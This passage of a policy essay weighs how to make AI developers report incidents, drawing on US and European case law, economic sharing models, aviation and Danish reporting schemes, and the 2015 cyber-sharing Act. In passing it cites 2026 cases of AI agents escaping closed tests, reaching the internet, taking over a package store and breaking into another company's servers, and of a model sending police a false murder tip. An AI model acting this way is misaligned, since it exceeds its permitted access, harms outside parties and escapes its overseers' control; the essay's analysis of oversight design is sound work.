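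The department abolished CIPAC in March 2025. The oil and gas sector then stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working group, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. ANCHOR-CI replaced CIPAC on July 1, 2026, adding regional, industry and cross-sector councils. CISA's director makes the final decision on who joins, and can remove members or appoint extra ones. Smart Cities Dive reports that councils must include companies of different sizes and from different places, and that ANCHOR-CI lasts two years unless the department renews it.

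Agency control over membership makes it harder for established companies to exclude rivals, but it also allows officials to exclude their critics. AI developers have reason to worry about this, since the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable a model earlier in 2026. The FDD brief recommends that CISA publish clear eligibility requirements, let sectors nominate their own representatives and explain its decisions. Murray noted that later bylaws would have to settle many such details.

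Accounts of ANCHOR-CI's legal protections conflict. Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks the liability protections that its predecessor, CIPAC, gave companies. *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, a summary from Health-ISAC, the health industry's sharing center, says the missing protection is against antitrust and regulatory exposure. The FDD brief concludes that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

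Companies may have felt better protected under CIPAC than its 2022 charter made them. The charter exempted the councils from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires advisory meetings to be open to the public, but it had no clause giving companies immunity from antitrust claims or other lawsuits. The notice creating ANCHOR-CI contains the same exemption, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. In both systems the public can still request records under freedom-of-information law, although exceptions cover trade secrets and some other material.

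A separate federal law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, but only temporarily. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that a stopgap kept those protections in place until December 11, 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries wanted them extended through 2035. An AI body's protections would be more reliable in a permanent statute than in a charter that one official can cancel.

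### Freedom of association in American law

A developer forced to join a body might object that freedom of association includes the freedom not to associate. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), lawyers who had to belong to the state bar challenged its use of their dues for political causes, including gun control and a freeze on nuclear weapons. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the bar could use compulsory dues to regulate lawyers and improve legal services, but not to pay for political activity unrelated to those purposes.

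The Court went further in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018). Mark Janus, an Illinois state employee, had declined to join a union but still had to pay it a fee toward the cost of bargaining on his behalf. The Court ruled five to four that such fees violated the free speech rights of public employees, reasoning that bargaining with a government is political. It overruled a 1977 decision that *Keller* had relied on, but it did not overrule *Keller*.

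These cases concerned individuals, but companies can make related arguments. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a mushroom producer objected to a compulsory levy that mainly paid for advertisements for mushrooms in general. It wanted to tell customers that its own brand was better. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, partly because the levy was not a minor part of a wider system of regulation.

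This argument could be made against the Frontier Model Forum if Congress required other developers to join and fund it. The Forum takes positions on policy, such as its view that many near misses should stay outside mandatory reporting. A developer that disagreed would be funding advocacy it opposed. The same objection could apply to Thomas's levy on computing providers if the body spent the money on lobbying.

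California separated its state bar's functions in 2018. The bar's specialist sections moved into a new voluntary association, while the bar continued to regulate lawyers, whom state law now calls "licensees" instead of members. A similar split would keep the Forum's policy advocacy separate from compulsory reporting.

### Two European cases and the duty to report

When the European Court of Human Rights reviews compulsory membership, it considers what kind of body the person has to join. In *Le Compte, Van Leuven and De Meyere v. Belgium* (1981), three doctors objected to compulsory membership of the national medical order, which had disciplined them. The Court held that the order was not an "association" for the purposes of freedom of association. Parliament had created it to protect public health and given it legal powers, and doctors remained free to form their own associations.

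In *Sigurjónsson v. Iceland* (1993), a Reykjavik taxi driver lost his license after he stopped paying dues to a drivers' association. The association helped supervise taxi services, but drivers had founded it under private law and it existed mainly to protect their interests. The Court ruled that forcing him to belong violated his freedom of association. A law requiring developers to join the Forum would more closely resemble this case, and a new public body the Belgian one.

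Companies can bring such claims in Europe too, though *Geotech Kancev v. Germany* (2016) suggests that a limited duty to pay may be lawful. A building company objected to paying into a welfare fund run by a union and employers' associations that it had not joined. The Court found no violation, partly because the fund could spend the contributions only on the welfare scheme.

A duty to report avoids most of these objections because the developer does not have to join anything, pay for anyone's campaign or appear to share its competitors' opinions. *Sigurjónsson* supports separating the duty from membership, since the Court observed that Iceland could have enforced drivers' duties without making them join the association. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report incidents without requiring them to join a body.

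The duty could still be challenged in the United States as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that the reports forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A confidential report of when an agent entered another company's servers and which credentials it used is much more factual. A statute would be harder to defend if it also made the developer declare whether its safety policies were adequate.

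## Whether compulsion brings out more information

A reporting law could bind the right companies, survive a constitutional challenge and still produce little useful information. Companies might report late, describe events vaguely or stop telling one another things they used to share. The case for compulsion has five premises:

1. Information about an incident helps people outside the company that has it.
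2. That company bears most of the cost of sharing it.
3. Companies therefore share less than would be best for everyone.
4. A legal duty makes them share more.
5. The extra information is worth more than any candor lost because of the duty.

Economic theory supports the first three reasonably well. The other two depend on how a legislature designs the duty, and there is less evidence for them.

### Who gains from a warning and who pays for it

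In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots about the embarrassing incident, but the warning, which could have prevented a crash, did not reach TWA. On December 1, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

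AI incidents vary more in how much others can learn from them. A flaw in one developer's private software may matter only to that developer, but many companies use package stores like the one OpenAI's agents took over in July 2026.

Companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach, according to a study cited in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015). A confidential report should cost much less, unless it leaks. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) recounts that in January 2003 the security company NGSS cut its ties with CERT, the Carnegie Mellon response team, accusing it of giving third parties, including potential competitors, details of vulnerabilities that NGSS had reported to it.

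### Why companies share too little

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that spend money to prevent breaches. When one shares what it has learned, the other gets some of the benefit free. In the simplest version, this benefit replaces the recipient's own spending dollar for dollar.

Suppose each company would spend $100,000 if it were on its own, and sharing passes on half the value of what a company spends. The formula then gives these results:

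| | Company A spends | Company B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Both share | $67,000 | $67,000 |
| Only B shares | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Both companies are equally secure in every row. They save a third of their costs if both share, but A saves more by taking B's information and giving nothing back. If A did share, B would cut its own spending and have less to pass on to A. The same is true for B, so neither shares when both are free to choose.

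Enforced sharing always lowers the two companies' combined costs in this model, but it does not always make them safer. In one example, a company that received information cut its own spending so much that its chance of a breach rose from 0.185% to 0.194%, though it was still better off financially. The model leaves out harm to people outside the two companies, who might be worse off.

Gal-Or and Ghose add competition for customers. In their model, two companies decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Sharing can make customers trust both products more and can soften price competition, so the companies share some information, and they share more when they are large and sell similar products. But they share less than they would if they coordinated to maximize their joint profits, and even that amount is below the best level for society.

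This model fits the Frontier Model Forum better than one in which nobody shares, because the Forum's members are large, close competitors that do exchange information. However, the result depends on sharing being good for sales, and news that an agent escaped from a test could make customers trust every developer less. Gal-Or and Ghose also find that companies may share less if the information lowers a rival's cost per sale, because the rival can then cut its prices.

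Both models support the premise that companies share too little, but neither can estimate how much the Forum's members are holding back.

### When reporting costs less than hiding

Gordon and colleagues assume that someone can enforce sharing at no cost. Laube and Böhme drop that assumption in their 2016 model. A company that reports a breach pays a disclosure cost, while one that hides a breach pays nothing extra unless an audit finds it, and then pays the disclosure cost plus a penalty. Reporting is cheaper when the chance of being found out is greater than the disclosure cost divided by the sum of that cost and the penalty.

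Suppose an AI developer learns that its agent has broken into another company's server. Reporting the incident would cost the developer $2 million in legal claims, staff time and lost business. The fine for hiding it is $1 million, the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53. If inspectors found the incident, the developer would pay both amounts, a total of $3 million. If there is a 10% chance of that, hiding the incident has an expected cost of $300,000, so a developer that cared only about money would stay silent.

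A legislature can change that calculation by raising the fine or making reports less costly. In the table, "protection" means that a statute keeps the report confidential and limits legal claims, but only for companies that come forward. This cuts their cost of reporting to $200,000.

| Arrangement | Cost of reporting | Cost if inspectors find a hidden incident | Chance of discovery needed to make reporting cheaper |
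|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, no protection | $2 million | $2 million | Reporting is never cheaper |
| Duty with a $1 million fine | $2 million | $3 million | Above 67% |
| Duty with an $18 million fine | $2 million | $20 million | Above 10% |
| Protection, no duty | $200,000 | $2 million | Above 10% |
| Protection and a $1 million fine | $200,000 | $3 million | Above 7% |

With these invented figures, protection alone encourages reporting as much as an $18 million fine would, and adding a $1 million fine helps a little more. But if the law also protected companies that inspectors caught hiding an incident, the chance of discovery needed to make companies report would rise from 7% to 17%. The safe harbor should therefore cover only companies that report before an investigator arrives.

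Audits are the expensive part of such a scheme. Laube and Böhme use the example of Germany, which had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012. If the penalty equaled the disclosure cost, the authorities would have to audit half of them, or 40,000 companies, each period. With a dozen AI developers, the same rule would require six audits.

AI audits would be harder, though. The model assumes that an audit finds every breach, whereas METR's reviewers had six days at OpenAI and could not examine the events of May. If an audit found only half of all hidden incidents, auditing every developer would still leave only a 50% chance of discovering a given incident. With a $1 million fine and no protection, that chance is too low to make reporting cheaper than hiding the incident.

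Heavy fines also fall on companies that honestly missed an incident, because auditors in the model cannot tell ignorance from concealment. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip its AI model had sent to the Philadelphia police. Fining the company as if it had known all along would be unfair, but excusing every company that did not know would reward those that avoided looking. A separate duty to monitor AI agents and keep logs would address this more directly.

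*Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a companion model in which companies under a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some enforcement practices can shift their priorities toward prevention. More spending on detection might still be welcome in AI, where several of the 2026 incidents went unnoticed for weeks.

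Some companies obey a reporting law because it is the law, or because they want help, and the model, which covers only costs, leaves out both motives. Swiss infrastructure operators sent about as many reports in the six months before fines became available as in the six months after.

### Protection without a duty in aviation and rail

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is the best-known example of a system that protects people who report incidents but doesn't require them to report. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares reporting in nine US industries, it has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, handed the system to NASA, which cannot. The FAA also consulted the aviation industry early in the design.

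Pilots have a personal reason to report. The FAA waives penalties for unintentional violations, but generally only if the pilot reports to NASA within ten days, and the waiver excludes crimes and accidents. The waiver is valuable only because the FAA might discover the violation another way. The voluntary system therefore depends partly on the FAA's strong powers elsewhere, and a safe harbor for AI developers would be worth less if they had little to fear from the law.

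The number of reports also does not measure how many events pilots left unreported, and a rise could mean either more danger or more willingness to report. The system is valuable mainly because it uncovers hazards, some of which no other source had captured.

NASA runs a similar system for American railroads, with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. One likely reason is that a railroad has to join before its employees can take part, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without an airline's permission. The Frontier Model Forum is like the railroad system because its members are companies. An AI scheme modeled more closely on the aviation system would let an engineer who saw an agent escape report it without the company's permission.

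The nine-industry study gives other reasons to doubt that the aviation model would suit AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but AI companies have almost no unions. An AI agency as close to developers as the FAA is to the airlines could also be at risk of regulatory capture.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

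The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers companies protection without requiring them to share anything. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the network address an attacker uses or a method of defeating a security control, and "defensive measures" against such threats. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections:

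- Companies that exchange this information are exempt from antitrust liability for doing so.
- They have protection from liability for monitoring their own systems and for disclosing personal information related to a threat.
- They keep legal privilege and trade secret protection for what they share.
- The public cannot obtain the information through freedom-of-information laws, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

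The same law led to Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service through which the cybersecurity agency CISA exchanges indicators with companies and other government bodies. The number of participants outside the federal government rose by 13% in 2019 and 2020, according to the inspector general of CISA's parent department (DHS OIG, 2022). The total number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to The Record, although the legal protection had not changed.

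The number of indicators fell by 93% over the same period. The Washington Times (2024) reported that this happened because one federal agency had stopped sharing over security concerns about transferring its data, so the fall is not good evidence that trust among companies collapsed.

The later recovery is just as misleading. HSToday's *OIG* reports that the number of indicators rose from about one million in 2023 to more than ten million in 2024, but one private participant supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection. The number of users had fallen 65% from its 2020 peak, and the inspector general criticized CISA for not doing enough to recruit participants.

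AIS therefore shows that legal protection does not guarantee participation. The protection may still have helped, since even fewer companies might have joined without it. The totals also do not measure candor, because a company can share many suspicious network addresses without admitting any mistakes.

According to Mondaq, a wider review was more favorable, with inspectors general from several departments finding that sharing under the Act had been adequate, although barriers remained.

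### The lapses of the 2015 Act

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and then let it lapse twice. The lapses are weak evidence of what happens when companies lose protection, because they were short and companies had reason to expect a renewal.

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | The Act became law | September 30, 2025 |
| October 1, 2025 | First lapse began, during a government shutdown | |
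| November 12, 2025 | Congress renewed the Act | January 30, 2026 |
| January 31, 2026 | Second lapse began | |
| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signed another renewal | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | A temporary funding law extended the Act | December 11, 2026 |

None of the renewals through February changed the Act's substance, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) confirms. The February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A company that had kept sharing information during a lapse therefore regained the Act's protection for that period.

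Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) describes the first lapse's effect on sharing as limited but gives no figures. Even if that is right, a permanent repeal might have a much larger effect, because a company's lawyers may accept a few weeks of uncertainty but not an indefinite loss of protection.

A continuing resolution extended the Act through December, so it did not lapse again on September 30, 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups had told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle, the government's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, depended on the Act's protections. The main obstacle to a longer renewal was Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the law, who wanted to address concerns about free speech.

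In early December the Act was still in force but due to expire in less than a week. The House had passed a defense bill containing the extension through 2035 that industry wanted, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that on December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step toward a large funding bill that might include the defense legislation, and that negotiations were continuing.

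Even a permanent Act would leave gaps for AI developers. It probably covers the technical flaw through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet, but it is much less clear whether it covers a frank account of why staff let a test continue after an alert. Other developers would find that kind of information the hardest to get.

### A duty with little protection

American data breach laws give a closer test of what a legal duty to report does on its own. Many states require companies that lose personal data to tell the people affected, and some also require a report to the state attorney general, who can take the company to court. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that mandatory reports to attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%.

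This is better evidence than a count of reports because it measures something that matters to the public. But the improvement may have come from deterrence, with companies protecting data more carefully to avoid having to report a breach, rather than from anyone learning from the reports.

Kesari also found that companies used gaps in the law. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed this gap, complaints fell by 13.1%. Vague rules had a similar effect in the car industry. When the US road safety regulator did not specify which defect documents it required, manufacturers denied defects or gave confusing answers. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the problem the regulator had identified.

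Deadlines do not ensure prompt reports. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, found that late reporting remained a systemic problem in Europe despite legal deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. One cause was the gap between what technical investigators produce and the information required on a legal form.

A duty to report can still supply most of an authority's information. By one estimate cited in the nine-industry study, 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database came from medical device manufacturers that had to file them. Some of those manufacturers might have reported voluntarily, but it seems unlikely that all would have.

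### Denmark's mandatory reports without punishment

Denmark combined a duty to report with strong protection for those who reported. Its air traffic controllers had been reluctant to report mistakes because they could be punished and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom-of-information law. In 2000 the head of the controllers' association described the problem on national television, and parliament passed a new law the following year.

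Under the 2001 law, aviation professionals had to report incidents, including many that harmed nobody, within 72 hours. Failing to report became an offense. In return, those who reported on time were generally safe from prosecution and discipline for what they had reported, except in cases such as accidents, gross negligence or drug and alcohol abuse. Officials who revealed a reporter's identity could face punishment.

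Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after. Most of the increase must have come from events that controllers would previously have kept quiet about or not thought worth reporting, since their mistakes could not have increased sixtyfold in a year.

Because the duty and the protection arrived together, the increase alone cannot show how much each contributed. The controllers' complaints before 2001 suggest that fear of punishment was the main obstacle, and NASA's two million voluntary reports show that, in aviation, protection can work without a duty. But the duty may have helped by making reporting a normal part of the job rather than a confession that a controller had to justify to colleagues.

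Denmark's reports also came from individuals in a profession with a strong safety culture. A controller who reports a mistake risks a career, while a company that reports one may also risk its share price, its customers and its lead over competitors. Protection from prosecution removes only some of those risks. Denmark's result is encouraging for AI, but lawmakers who copy its law should not expect a sixtyfold increase in reports.

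### The Frontier Model Forum's warning

The Frontier Model Forum warns that if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, "organizations will rationally limit what they share". The economic models make this plausible. If a developer tells five competitors about an incident, any of them could reveal it, deliberately or by accident.

How much sharing would shrink depends on what triggers the duty to report. If the law requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, a developer that has already reported gains no legal advantage by hiding the incident from the Forum. Only a developer that wants to break the law has a new reason to keep quiet, since telling competitors raises its chance of being caught. If the duty instead began when a developer shared information with the Forum, even an honest developer could postpone it by saying nothing,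 so a legislature should avoid that design.

The warning is more convincing when it is unclear whether an event meets the legal definition. Engineers often need to discuss a strange result before they know what it means. If their early messages could later be evidence that the company knew about an incident, its lawyers might want to approve each one, which would make the exchange slower and less frank.

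No published study measures how much less candid AI developers would be if reporting were compulsory, and the evidence from the electricity industry consists mainly of interviews. The risk is real enough to consider when designing a law, but the evidence is too weak to justify rejecting such a law altogether.

A safe harbor could reduce the loss. The broadest kind would excuse a developer from all penalties and lawsuits over an incident it reports. That would encourage reporting, but victims such as Hugging Face would have to pay for the damage, and a careless developer could repeatedly escape penalties by reporting. A narrower kind would let regulators and victims pursue the developer but prevent them from using its report as evidence, much like Australia's limited-use rule. This is fairer to victims, but it would lower the cost of reporting by less than the 90% assumed in the example, so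 the law would also need higher fines or more audits.

Another reply is to separate the people who receive reports from those who punish companies. NASA's independence from the FAA is more convincing than the internal barriers at NERC, the electricity regulator, because NASA has no power to penalize an airline. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning and accountability, since the two goals often require opposite designs. It adds that regulators may avoid asking for reports that would make their own work look bad. An outside recipient has less reason to avoid them.

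Separating the body that receives reports from the agency that enforces the rules can delay urgent action, as under NIS2. A statute could let the recipient pass a report of imminent danger to the enforcement agency but bar the agency from using that report to impose a fine.

The Forum would leave many near misses to voluntary sharing, and most of the industries in the nine-industry study do something similar. Near misses are far more common than serious harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

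A duty to report only incidents that cause serious damage would not have covered OpenAI's containment failures of May 2026, which were among the year's most useful warnings. A voluntary channel would have received reports of them only if OpenAI had chosen to share them.

A middle course, following Denmark's example, would require developers to report certain near misses but not fine them for what they disclose on time. The list of reportable events could be short and include, for example, any case in which an agent reaches the internet from a closed test or gains administrator control of a system without permission. A few dozen developers would probably not overwhelm an agency with such reports. Developers could send a brief notice first and their analysis later, which would also answer the Forum's concern that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports. They could continue to discuss less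 clear-cut events among themselves.
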